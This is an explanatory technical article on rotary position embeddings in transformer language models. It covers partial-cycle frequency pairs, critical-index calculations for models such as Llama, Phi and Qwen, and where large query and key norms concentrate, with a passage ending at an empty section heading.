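# Rotary embedding frequencies that do not complete a cycle within the context window, and their effect on long-context attention

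## How does a rotary embedding turn distance into an attention score?

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) gives a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, information about the order of its input. Su, Lu and colleagues introduced it in *RoFormer* (2021), and most language models with published designs now use it. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026), a survey current to August 2026, lists Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 among the models that use it. Kimi K3 is an exception and has no explicit position encoding in its attention.

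RoPE rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by angles that grow with a token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others extremely slowly. The slowest don't complete a single turn over the longest text the model sees in training, yet these pairs often hold some of the largest values in trained models. Explaining how this affects attention over long texts requires a little trigonometry and a few basics about attention.

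### Queries, keys and softmax

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer contains several attention heads, which let each token draw information from other tokens. A head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, calculated by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The higher the score, the more of the second token's value the head passes to the first token.

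Two steps come between the scores and the output. The causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever the key comes later in the text than the query, so that a token can draw only on itself and on what precedes it. Softmax then converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

Most models divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension before this step. The examples below omit this division, which changes only the scale of the scores.

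Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of −33, −34 and −35. A component that lowers every score by 35 therefore has no effect on the weights, but one that lowers the scores of nearby tokens by 35 and those of distant tokens by 30 favours the distant tokens, even though all its contributions are negative.

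A plain dot product does not depend on the tokens' positions. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that, without position information, a single head working alone cannot reliably attend to the previous token, which is a common thing for a head to do. Their proof uses a three-token text made of a start marker followed by the same word twice. The last token's query scores both copies of the word identically, so neither copy can receive more than half of the attention weight.

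### Rotary pairs

RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into rotary pairs, each consisting of two coordinates that it treats as a point in a plane. A head with rotary dimension d has d/2 such pairs, numbered here from 0. For a token at position m, the model rotates pair i counterclockwise by the angle mθ_i, where θ_i is the pair's rotation frequency in radians per token:

θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

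The constant b is the base. Su and colleagues set it to 10,000, Llama 3 uses 500,000, and Qwen3 uses 1,000,000. The value vectors are not rotated.

A pair's period, 2π/θ_i, is the number of tokens it takes to make a full turn. With d = 128 and b = 10,000, pair 0 turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token and has a period of 6.3 tokens. Pair 63, the slowest, has a period of about 54,400 tokens. When a model is trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, pair 63 covers less than a thirteenth of a turn, and some other pairs also don't complete a full turn.

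Some models rotate only part of each vector. In Phi-1, a small code model from Microsoft, RoPE acts on 32 of the 64 coordinates in each head. The other 32, called unrotated or NoPE dimensions, add an ordinary dot product to the score regardless of distance.

### From positions to distance

Although RoPE rotates each vector according to its absolute position, the score depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. Write R(α) for a rotation by the angle α, and consider one pair with frequency θ, with the query q at position m and the key k at position n. The pair contributes

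(R(mθ)q)ᵀ(R(nθ)k) = qᵀR(mθ)ᵀR(nθ)k = qᵀR((n − m)θ)k

The last step works because transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so the two rotations combine into one by the difference of their angles. Moving both tokens a thousand places along the text leaves the contribution unchanged.

The same result looks simpler in terms of lengths and angles. Let φ be the counterclockwise angle from the query to the key within the pair, before any rotation, and let p = m − n be the distance. Because of the causal mask, p is never negative. RoPE turns the query by mθ and the key by only nθ, so the query gains pθ on the key, and the angle from query to key shrinks from φ to φ − θp. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and rotation does not alter lengths. So the pair contributes

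|q| |k| cos(φ − θp)

and the attention score is the sum of these terms over all pairs, plus whatever the unrotated dimensions add.

The sign in front of θp depends on which way one measures the angle. *TriAttention* (2026) measures it from key to query and so has a plus sign, with identical results. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, defines φ as above but writes φ + θp, which looks like a sign error. He finds that the Phi-1 heads with the largest vectors in pair 0, where θ = 1, have φ close to 1 radian, and concludes that they favour the previous token. That conclusion follows from cos(φ − θp), which peaks at p = 1, not from cos(φ + θp).

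Only θ in the formula is fixed in advance. The lengths and the angle φ depend on the query and key, and so on the content of the two tokens. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, because a change of content can also shift the distance at which a pair contributes most. They tested the effect with a puzzle in which the model must find a given character in a string, then report the character a stated number of places to its left or right. A transformer with RoPE reached 11% accuracy, while a version whose angles depended only on position and a learned constant for each frequency reached 95%. The puzzle is artificial and the gap on ordinary text was far smaller, but the result shows that mixing content and distance in φ can reduce accuracy.

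### A worked example

In a head with d = 128 and b = 10,000, pair 0 is fast, with θ = 1, and pair 48 is slow, with θ = 0.001. The slow pair has a period of 6,283 tokens, so it would not complete a turn in a 4,096-token text. In this example, we assume that |q||k| is 4 in the fast pair and 10 in the slow one, and that φ = 1 in the fast pair. In the slow pair, the key points either the same way as the query (φ = 0) or the opposite way (φ = π).

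| Distance p | Fast pair | Slow pair, φ = 0 | Total | Slow pair, φ = π | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 10.00 | 12.16 | −10.00 | −7.84 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 14.00 | −10.00 | −6.00 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 9.95 | 10.11 | −9.95 | −9.79 |
| 4,000 | −3.88 | −6.54 | −10.41 | 6.54 | 2.66 |

The fast pair clearly distinguishes the previous token, but it is nearly useless for measuring long distances because its contribution changes from −3.88 at 4,000 tokens to +3.70 at 4,003.

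The slow pair's contribution changes by only 0.05 over the first hundred tokens, so it adds nearly the same amount to each nearby token's score, and softmax ignores a constant added to every score. The pair therefore affects attention only when near and far tokens are compared. By 4,000 tokens it has turned through 4 radians, a little under two thirds of a circle, and its contribution has changed sign. The distant token scores far below the near ones if φ = 0 but above all of them if φ = π, even with the same speeds, lengths and distances.

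### Does the score fall with distance?

Li lists the idea that attention falls steadily with distance among the common misunderstandings of position encoding. It is a version of a claim often made about RoPE, that attention scores decay as tokens get further apart. Su and colleagues introduced that claim as a reason for their choice of frequencies, arguing that distant tokens should be less related.

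Su and colleagues derived an upper bound on the size of the score. Each pair can be represented by an arrow of length 1 at the angle pθ_i. At distance zero, the arrows all point the same way, so their sum is as long as possible. As the distance p grows, the arrows fan out and partly cancel. The bound is the total length of the running sums of these arrows, multiplied by the largest difference between the query-key products of neighbouring pairs. In the paper's plot, the average length of the running sums falls over distances up to about 250 tokens.

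A score can rise with distance even as the upper bound on its absolute value falls. In the table, with φ = π, the total rises from −7.84 at distance 0 to 2.66 at distance 4,000, although its absolute value shrinks. The bound holds for any query and key, but concluding that the score itself decays requires an assumption about how they line up. Barbero and colleagues take the underlying intuition to concern queries and keys that are already aligned, with φ = 0 in every pair. Every cosine then starts at 1, its maximum, so moving away from distance 0 can only lower it. Queries and keys that start out misaligned can become aligned as the distance grows.

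Barbero and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3.1 that for any non-zero query and any distance r, some key makes the score largest at exactly that distance. One such key is a copy of the query with each pair turned ahead by rθ_i, so that φ_i = rθ_i. The score at distance p is then the sum of |q_i|² cos(θ_i(r − p)). The cosines all equal 1 at p = r and at no other whole-number distance, so the score is largest at r. The proposition establishes only that such a key exists, but Barbero and colleagues also found heads in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that attend to the previous token by a construction very close to this one.

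If the coordinates of queries and keys are independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance (Proposition 3.2). Rotating such vectors does not change their distribution, so it affects neither the mean nor the spread of the scores. Barbero and colleagues also found numerically that scores between vectors whose entries are all equal declined with distance, while scores between Gaussian vectors did not.

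A narrower kind of decay holds despite these objections. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) considers how much higher, on average, a near-copy of the query scores as a key than a random key does. At distance p, this advantage is proportional to the sum of cos(pθ_i) over all pairs. The sum equals d/2 at distance zero and tends to shrink from there. With a small enough base, it drops below zero at some distances, where the random key scores higher on average. *CoPE* (2026) usefully separates this loss of discrimination from the falling upper bound. But the sum weights every pair equally, and trained models have much larger queries and keys in some pairs than in others.

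Trained models do not produce Gaussian vectors either, and here the evidence again partly supports decay. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, average the score over queries and keys and study how that average depends on distance. They prove that if the content part of the score is positive on average, near tokens have a higher average score than very distant ones. We can infer little about real models from the theorem alone, because the constants in its proof require a base above 10^55, while the models in Li's survey use bases between 10^4 and 10^7.

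They sampled 10,000 pairs of attention scores from a RoPE model with 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one score was for tokens up to 100 positions apart and the other for tokens 10,000 to 10,100 apart. The near score was higher by 4.1 on average, which softmax turns into roughly a sixtyfold difference in weight. The average gap was 0.03 in a model trained on the same text with their own alternative encoding, so the result probably can't be explained only by the fact that ordinary prose depends mostly on nearby words. However, this is one RoPE model, and its main training stage used 8,000-token texts, so unfamiliar distances may account for some of the gap.

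Both sets of results fit the cosine formula. RoPE allows scores to decay with distance but does not force them to, and a trained model can still favour near tokens on average. *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that two identical keys at different distances from the same query will generally get different scores, but that distance alone does not determine which is higher. The order also depends on the lengths and starting angles in each pair of dimensions, which the model learns in training.

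## Which rotation frequencies never complete a cycle in the training window?

A pair's contribution to the attention score, |q||k|cos(φ − θp), completes a full cycle only if the distance p is large enough for θp to reach 2π. During training, p is always smaller than L, the length of the longest training sequence, so the slowest pairs rotate through only part of the circle.

### The 2π/L condition

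Pair i falls short of a full turn during training if its period is longer than L:

2π/θ_i > L, or equivalently θ_i < 2π/L

Pairs that meet this condition are partial-cycle pairs, and the rest are full-cycle pairs. Substituting θ_i = b^(−2i/d) shows where in the numbering the change occurs:

b^(−2i/d) < 2π/L

b^(2i/d) > L/2π

i > (d/2)·log_b(L/2π)

The right-hand side of the last line is the critical index. It is rarely a whole number, so the index of the first partial-cycle pair is usually the next whole number above it.

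*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces the formula to explain why models fail on texts longer than L. Its "critical dimension" counts coordinates instead of pairs, so it is the critical index rounded up, then doubled. For Meta's Llama 2, it is 92 of the 128 coordinates in each head, which leaves 36 coordinates, or 18 partial-cycle pairs.

Jonasson independently reached the same bound while looking for pairs whose contribution to the score stays below its distance-zero value throughout the window. A pair that completes a turn returns to its starting value, so only pairs with θ < 2π/L can qualify.

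### Worked values for five models

Phi-1's 32 rotated coordinates make 16 rotary pairs, and its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, gives a length of 2,048 tokens. Hugging Face also hosts a copy of the Phi configuration code, with a base of 10,000. The calculation is then:

L/2π = 2,048/6.283 = 326

log_b(326) = ln 326 / ln 10,000 = 5.787/9.210 = 0.628

critical index = 16 × 0.628 = 10.05

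Pairs 11 to 15 never complete a turn within the 2,048-token window. Pair 10 only just does, with a period of 1,987 tokens. Jonasson gives its total rotation over the window as 6.38 radians, but 2,048 × θ₁₀ is 6.48. Both figures exceed 2π (6.28), so the discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion.

The same steps give the other rows below. *LongRoPE2* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the settings for Phi-3-mini, a later Microsoft model. The last row uses the configuration of a 32-layer model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, taken from a copy on Hugging Face, with L set to the configured maximum length.

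| Model | Base | L | L/2π | Critical index | Partial-cycle pairs | Turn made by slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 10,000 | 2,048 | 326 | 16 × 0.62829 = 10.05 | 11–15 (5 of 16) | 0.058 |
| Phi-3-mini | 10,000 | 2,048 | 326 | 48 × 0.62829 = 30.16 | 31–47 (17 of 48) | 0.039 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 4,096 | 652 | 64 × 0.70355 = 45.03 | 46–63 (18 of 64) | 0.075 |
| Llama-3-8B | 500,000 | 8,192 | 1,304 | 64 × 0.54663 = 34.98 | 35–63 (29 of 64) | 0.003 |
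| Qwen3.5 (32 layers) | 10,000,000 | 262,144 | 41,722 | 32 × 0.66005 = 21.12 | 22–31 (10 of 32) | 0.007 |

The Llama 3 count agrees with *CoPE*, which also has 29 incomplete pairs and a critical dimension of 70.

Two of these models have a pair whose period nearly equals the training window. Llama 2's pair 45 has a period of 4,080 tokens in a 4,096-token window, and Llama 3's pair 35 has a period of 8,219 in a window of 8,192. Llama 2's pair therefore counts as full-cycle and Llama 3's as partial-cycle, although both cover practically the same angles. The cut-off is useful for counting pairs, but the rotation doesn't change abruptly there.

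Thresholds other than one full turn can also be sensible. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) treat the combined contribution of the fast pairs as random noise around zero. They therefore need a stricter test, which requires a pair to turn often enough for its average over the window to be close to zero.

Each pair that completes a cycle in training goes through all its own angles, but longer distances still produce new combinations of angles across pairs. In *Resonance RoPE*, Wang, Kobyzev and colleagues (2024) rounded every period to a whole number of tokens and calculated that the full-cycle pairs of Llama 2 would still take more than 7 × 10^51 tokens to repeat their joint pattern.

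The value of L can be hard to determine. Jonasson uses each model's configured maximum, which he lists as 163,840 tokens for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 32 rotary pairs. With a base of 10,000, every pair would complete a cycle within that length, because L/2π would be about 26,000, which exceeds the base. Yet he draws his bounds for pairs 23 to 31, which are the pairs that would not complete a cycle in 4,096 tokens (32 × 0.7035 = 22.5). Since 163,840 is exactly 40 times 4,096, his table probably lists the length after a context extension that also slowed the rotations.

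The Qwen3.5 row needs similar caution. If most of its training used 32,768-token texts, for example, 15 of its pairs, rather than 10, would have stayed incomplete for most of training.

### Raising the base and lengthening the text

The fraction of pairs that are partial-cycle is roughly

1 − ln(L/2π)/ln b

The number of pairs in a head drops out, leaving only the base and the training length, which pull in opposite directions. A larger base slows every pair except pair 0, as *LeRoPE* (2026) also notes, and so pushes more periods past L. Longer training texts give the slow pairs more room to turn. For a head with 64 rotary pairs, the number of partial-cycle pairs is:

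| Base | L = 4,096 | L = 8,192 | L = 32,768 | L = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 32 | 29 | 22 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 33 | 30 | 24 | 17 |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta doubled the training length and multiplied the base by 50. The longer texts alone would have cut the number of partial-cycle pairs from 18 to 14, but with the larger base it rose to 29. Llama 3 would have needed training texts of about 64,000 tokens to keep Llama 2's proportion of these pairs at a base of 500,000.

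The number of pairs that never complete a cycle depends on the logarithm of the base, so raising the base from 500,000 to 1,000,000 adds only one or two. Doubling the training window L removes about five pairs at a base of 10,000 and between three and four at 500,000.

The models in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) have 32 rotation pairs and a fixed training length of 2,048 tokens. The first pair that does not complete a cycle within that length is pair 21 when the base is 10,000 and pair 14 when it is 1,000,000, and both have a period of 2,650 tokens. The larger base therefore increases the number of partial-cycle pairs from 11 to 18. When models have different bases, comparing periods with the training length is more informative than comparing pair numbers.

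With a small enough base, every pair completes a cycle in the training window. Liu and colleagues calculate that this happens within 4,096 tokens if the base is 652 (4,096/2π) or less. The exact limit for a 128-coordinate head is slightly higher, about 720, because the slowest pair has an exponent of 126/128, not 1. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with a base of 500, it performed better on texts longer than the trained length.

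### How far do the partial-cycle pairs turn?

Partial-cycle pairs range from some that nearly close the circle to others that hardly leave their starting point. Liu and colleagues single out a quarter turn and a half turn as milestones. Until θp reaches a quarter turn, its cosine stays positive. At half a turn the cosine reaches its minimum and begins to rise again, so only a pair that goes further produces the same cosine at two different distances. Sorting the pairs by how far they get within L gives:

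| Model | Half a turn or more | A quarter to a half | Less than a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 11 | 12 | 13–15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 31–33 | 34–37 | 38–47 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46–49 | 50–54 | 55–63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35–38 | 39–41 | 42–63 |
| Qwen3.5 (32 layers) | 22 | 23 | 24–31 |

Llama 3 has 11 more partial-cycle pairs than Llama 2, but it has fewer that turn at least a quarter of a circle (7 versus 9), so the whole increase is in pairs that turn less than that. A larger base spreads the same number of pairs over a wider range of frequencies, so fewer fall in any given part of the range, including just below 2π/L.

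A small rotation can matter, depending on the starting angle φ between the query and key. Llama 2's slowest pair turns by 27 degrees over the whole window. If the query and key begin aligned (φ = 0), the pair's contribution falls by only 11%. If they begin at right angles (φ = π/2), it rises from zero to 46% of |q||k|, which could be a large change if the pair's vectors are long.

Llama 3's slowest pair rotates much less, turning by just over one degree in 8,192 tokens. This lowers the pair's contribution to the attention score by about 0.02% if its query and key vectors start aligned, and raises it to only 2% of |q||k| if they start at right angles. Unless the vectors are extremely long, this pair behaves almost like an unrotated dimension. Wu and colleagues calculate that even at 32,768 tokens, the slowest pair makes only about 0.01 turns, while the fastest makes more than 5,215.

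### Long distances are rare in training

These fractions describe the largest rotation that can occur in training, but the relative rotation between most token pairs is much smaller. A full sequence of L tokens contains L − r token pairs at distance r. With L = 4,096, there are 4,095 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at distance 4,095, the first and last tokens. The share of token pairs at least xL apart is approximately (1 − x)², so about a quarter are more than half a window apart and only about 1% are more than nine tenths apart.

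Half of all token pairs in Llama 2's window are less than about 1,200 tokens apart. Over those distances, the slowest rotary pair turns by less than 8 degrees. Rotary pair 45 counts as completing a cycle within the window, but it makes a full turn for only 120 of the 8.4 million token pairs in a full window.

Real training data contain even fewer long distances, since many documents are shorter than L. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the distances between tokens in SlimPajama, a widely used training corpus, with documents cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens. Fewer than 20% of token pairs were at least 1,024 tokens apart, and fewer than 5% were at least 1,536 apart. If every piece had been 2,048 tokens long, the shares would have been 25% and 6%.

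Developers can fill the window by packing several short documents into it, but this does not necessarily supply useful examples of long distances. If attention can cross from one document to another, the L − r count applies again, but many of the distant token pairs connect unrelated texts. If a mask blocks attention between documents, those pairs contribute nothing. With such a mask, in the extreme case where every 4,096-token window holds eight 512-token documents, no distance would exceed 511, and Llama 2's settings would leave 33 rotary pairs incomplete instead of 18.

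An and colleagues also tested whether the number of examples at a distance affects how well a model uses it. They trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama, with windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They then hid four six-digit numbers in a text and recorded the longest text in which each model could still find at least two.

The model with the longer window could handle a distance of 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. But by the time each model could handle 1,280 tokens, it had trained on about 100 billion examples at that distance. This suggests that the number of examples matters more than the maximum length. The evidence is limited to two models and one retrieval task. It also can't separate the effect of slow rotary pairs from that of fast ones, because every pair has fewer examples at long distances.

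Shang and colleagues argue that the partial-cycle pairs, and some just above them in frequency, get too little training because ordinary text rarely requires a connection across the whole window. The effective boundary should therefore have a lower pair number than the critical index. To find it, they searched for the frequency changes that best let a model recall a passage from the start of a very long text. The search put the boundary at pair 25 instead of 31 in Phi-3-mini, and at pair 30 instead of 35 in Llama-3-8B.

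Both of these pairs make about 2.7 or 2.8 turns within L, even though the models have different bases and training lengths. However, the search considered only boundaries between the pair that makes ten turns and the theoretical boundary, so it could move the boundary earlier but not later. It also measured which frequency changes help at 128,000 tokens, which is only indirect evidence of how well the original training covered each pair.

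## Where do the large query and key magnitudes sit?

Researchers can calculate the critical index without running the model, but to find which rotary pairs have the longest query and key vectors, they must feed text to a trained model and record the vector lengths in each pair. Several groups have done this, and all find the longest vectors mainly in slow pairs. It is less clear how slow those pairs are, partly because the groups measure different things.

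### Four measures of magnitude

Barbero and colleagues use the average norm, the length of the query or key vector in a pair, averaged over tokens. A pair contributes |q||k|cos(φ − θp) to the attention score, so a pair with short vectors can't change the score much. Long vectors can contribute a large amount or almost nothing, depending on the angle φ, which the norm doesn't measure.

Jonasson averages the vectors and then takes the length of the result, which he calls the radius. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. Suppose every key has length 10 in a certain pair, so the average norm is 10. The radius is also 10 if all the keys point the same way, 6.4 if they spread evenly over half a circle, and zero if half of them point one way and half the opposite way. A large radius, unlike a large average norm, therefore requires a stable direction. Jonasson takes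 the vectors before RoPE rotates them. After the rotation, even perfectly aligned keys would point in different directions at different positions.

He found that in pair 12, one of Phi-1's slow pairs, the spread of directions fell quickly as the radius grew. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* likewise finds that queries and keys form tight clusters, separate from each other. But a mean can hide exceptions, since the radius barely changes if two tokens in a text of 800 have keys that point elsewhere, as the first token's key often does.

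*Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) introduces a third measure, the band index. A head's dominant pair is the one that most often has the longest key vector across the tokens in a text. The band index is the average position of the dominant pairs over all heads and layers. This single number makes models easy to compare, but it can correspond to a pair that is not dominant in any head. For example, if pair 40 were dominant in half the heads and pair 60 in the other half, the index would be 50. The index also doesn't show how much longer the dominant pair's vectors are than the others.

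Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, prefer a measure based on the attention score, which they call energy. They write a pair's contribution to the score as a·cos(θp) + b·sin(θp), then average a² + b² over texts and token pairs. Since a is |q||k|cos φ and b is |q||k|sin φ, a² + b² equals |q|²|k|². Energy therefore doesn't depend on the angle φ, and neither do the norms, although the paper contrasts energy with the norms as a direct measure of each frequency's contribution to the score.

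The energy combines queries and keys, so a pair with long queries can still have low energy if its keys are short. It also exaggerates differences in length. If a pair's queries and keys are both twice as long as another pair's, its energy is 16 times as high.

A pair can have a high value on any of these measures and still not affect attention, because the softmax output does not change if the pair adds the same amount to every score.

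### Average norms in Gemma and Llama

Barbero and colleagues ran ten Shakespeare quotations through Gemma 7B, which has 128 rotary pairs in each head, and averaged each pair's query and key norms over the 16 heads in each layer. In every layer, the slow pairs had much larger norms than the rest. The first and last layers also had some large norms in fast pairs.

Separate plots for each head of the first layer linked the long vectors in fast pairs to two heads in particular, one that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token. Many heads also had distinct high-norm bands, narrow ranges of pairs with especially long vectors, mostly among the slow pairs.

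Barbero and colleagues give the vectors for one such band, pair 118 of a head that attends to apostrophes. For every token except the first, the query is close to (−4.1, 11.3) and the key is close to (11.2, −3.5), with lengths of about 12.0 and 11.7. Since the vectors are nearly the same for all these tokens, the average norm and the radius are both large. The first token's query and key are much shorter, at about 2.0 and 2.8. Pair 118 makes about 0.27 of a turn over Gemma's 8,192-token training window.

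The pattern hardly depends on the input text. Barbero and colleagues also tested Italian, Chinese, Python code and additions of large integers, and the query norms were distributed over the pairs in much the same way. This suggests that the model's weights determine where the large values sit.

They found no such pattern in Gemma's value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, and conclude that RoPE causes the pattern in the queries and keys. The comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't settle it, because the head also uses the vectors differently, adding values together but comparing keys with queries. Comparing the queries and keys of models trained with and without RoPE would be a cleaner test.

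Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, again with no pattern in the value vectors. Its high-norm bands begin at roughly pair 40 of 64. Barbero and colleagues compare the rotation frequency there with the frequency at which Gemma's bands begin, about 0.0006 radians per token. They give Llama's frequency as 0.0001, but 500,000^(−40/64) is about 0.0003. The corrected figure is closer to Gemma's, which strengthens their argument that the bands begin at similar frequencies even though Llama's base is 50 times Gemma's.

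By the same estimate, Gemma's bands begin at about pair 102. Its critical index is 99.7 with a base of 10,000 and 8,192-token texts, so the bands begin almost exactly where the pairs stop completing a turn. Llama 3's critical index was 35 in its original 8,192-token window, so its bands begin a few pairs after that index.

In *RoSA*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that query magnitudes in Llama-2-7B were largest in the slow pairs, while developing an efficient fine-tuning method. The strength of the pattern varied between layers. Their plot shows individual coordinates and has two regions of large values, one in each half of the head. Both regions belong to the same rotary pairs, because common implementations of RoPE pair each coordinate in the first half with its counterpart in the second. Jonasson's plot of Phi-1 has two bands for the same reason.

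### How many large keys are in partial-cycle pairs?

To test whether the large values are in partial-cycle pairs, Jonasson counted keys with a radius above a threshold, treating each rotary pair in each head and layer as a separate case. Phi-1 has 12,288 such cases and Llama-2-7B has 65,536. The first version of his paper, from March 2025, gives the following counts, with the share that falls in partial-cycle pairs in brackets:

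| Model | Partial-cycle pairs | Threshold 6 | Threshold 9 | Threshold 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 5 of 16 | 634 (97%) | 252 (99%) | 46 (100%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 18 of 64 | 1,242 (95%) | 730 (100%) | 180 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9 of 32 | 640 (92%) | 464 (100%) | 352 (100%) |

If the outliers were spread evenly over the pairs, only 31% of them would be in partial-cycle pairs in Phi-1, and 28% in Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The actual shares are at least 92% at every threshold. The three models have quite different designs. Phi-1 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite rotate only part of each vector, while Llama 2 rotates all of it.

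However, most partial-cycle pairs have no unusually long keys. Jonasson's counts imply that about 16% of the partial-cycle cases in Phi-1 reach the lowest threshold, compared with 0.2% of the full-cycle cases, and that the figures for Llama 2 are about 6% and 0.1%. Failing to complete a cycle is therefore almost a requirement for a large radius, but it is a poor predictor of which pairs will have one.

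In Phi-1, the largest radius rises sharply between pair 10, which makes 1.03 turns in the training window, and pair 11, which makes 0.58. This fits a limit of one full turn, but Phi-1 has too few pairs to locate the limit precisely. A limit of 0.7 turns, for example, would fit equally well.

A few large values occur outside the partial-cycle range, such as pair 0 in the Phi-1 heads that favour the previous token. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, pair 21 is nearly as large as the outliers in some cases, although it makes about one and a half turns in 4,096 tokens.

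In each layer, the DeepSeek model computes one rotary key for every token and shares it among 16 query heads. Jonasson counts that key 16 times, so the 640 outliers at the lowest threshold are only 40 distinct ones, of which 37 are in partial-cycle pairs. The percentage is the same either way, but it is based on far fewer distinct outliers than the table shows.

The count of nine partial-cycle pairs also depends on treating the 163,840 tokens that Jonasson lists for this model as an extended length, with the rotations slowed 40-fold. A slowed pair then turns by the same angle over the long window as the original pair did over 4,096 tokens:

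(θ_i/40) × 163,840 = θ_i × 4,096

The boundary between full-cycle and partial-cycle pairs therefore stays between pairs 22 and 23. Another of Jonasson's figures supports this. He derives a lower bound of π + θL/2 for the angle between query and key, and reports that this bound averages 4.26 radians over DeepSeek's partial-cycle pairs. Pairs 23 to 31 give that average with the original frequencies and L = 4,096.

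### How far does the high-norm band turn?

Partial-cycle pairs turn by such different amounts that it matters which of them hold the large values. Oka and colleagues calculated the band index for five models, using 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text. The number of turns, which they do not calculate, is the rotation frequency at each band index multiplied by the training length they list and divided by 2π.

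| Model | Base | L | Partial-cycle pairs | Band index | Turns at band index | Turns by slowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 10,000 | 8,192 | 100–127 | 116.7 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 4,096 | 46–63 | 53.5 | 0.29 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3-8B | 500,000 | 8,192 | 35–63 | 43.4 | 0.18 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000,000 | 40,960 | 41–63 | 51.0 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| Phi-3-small | 1,000,000 | 8,192 | 34–63 | 36.7 | 0.48 | 0.002 |

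In all five models, the band index falls on a partial-cycle pair that completes between a tenth and half of a turn. Phi-1 also fits this range, with bands around pair 12, which completes 0.33 turns in 2,048 tokens.

The band usually rotates faster than the slowest pairs. Llama 3 has 20 pairs slower than its band index and Phi-3-small has 27, and the slowest of these barely rotate. Barbero and colleagues describe Gemma as mostly using the lowest frequencies, which is fair for that model. Gemma's base is 10,000, so even its slowest pair rotates half as far as the band, and little of the frequency range lies below the band. The description fits models with large bases less well.

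These turn counts are rough because the band index is an average over heads. Heads that attend to the current or previous token can have a very fast dominant pair, which lowers the average. If pair 0 were dominant in a tenth of Llama 2's heads, the other heads would have to average about 59.5 to give an index of 53.5. Their band would then make 0.12 turns instead of 0.29. The true bands may therefore be slower than those in the table.

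The training length is another source of error, especially for Qwen3. If its band formed during training on shorter texts with a smaller base, the settings in the table would give the wrong number of turns. With a base of 10,000 and 4,096-token texts, the same pair would make 0.42 turns instead of 0.11.

Oka and colleagues also mapped query norms within Llama-3-8B. At one head position, they found a band in all 32 layers, and it was generally clearer in the deeper ones. When they compared all heads within a layer, however, the first layer had a well-defined band at almost the same pair in every head, while the last layer had a fainter one whose position shifted slightly between heads. The band's location therefore seems more consistent than its strength.

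The band index also changes little when developers extend a trained model to longer texts. It moved from 53.5 to 51.9 in a version of Llama 2 extended to 64,000 tokens, from 43.4 to 40.5 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 36.7 to 39.3 in the extended version of Phi-3-small.

### When does the band appear in training?

The large values develop during training. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie measured the energy of each pair in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, with random weights and after training. With random weights, the energy was spread almost evenly over the pairs, as expected, since random weights treat all coordinates alike. After training, most of the energy was in a limited range of slow pairs.

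The distribution was largely the same for two sets of prompts, one of general instructions and one of school mathematics problems. This agrees with what Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma using different languages and code.

Oka and colleagues provide some evidence of when the change happens, which a comparison of random and fully trained weights can't show. They trained a 16-layer model on 512-token texts from Wikipedia, with a base of 10,000. After one pass through the training data, the key norms showed no band. The band was there after six passes and stayed in the same place until training ended after 205.

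Six passes are about 3% of the training, or roughly 600 million tokens, and fall in the period when the model was improving fastest. The band therefore forms early, at least in this model. Large language models are usually trained on far more text, with much less repetition, so the 3% figure may not apply to them.

### Large keys and compression

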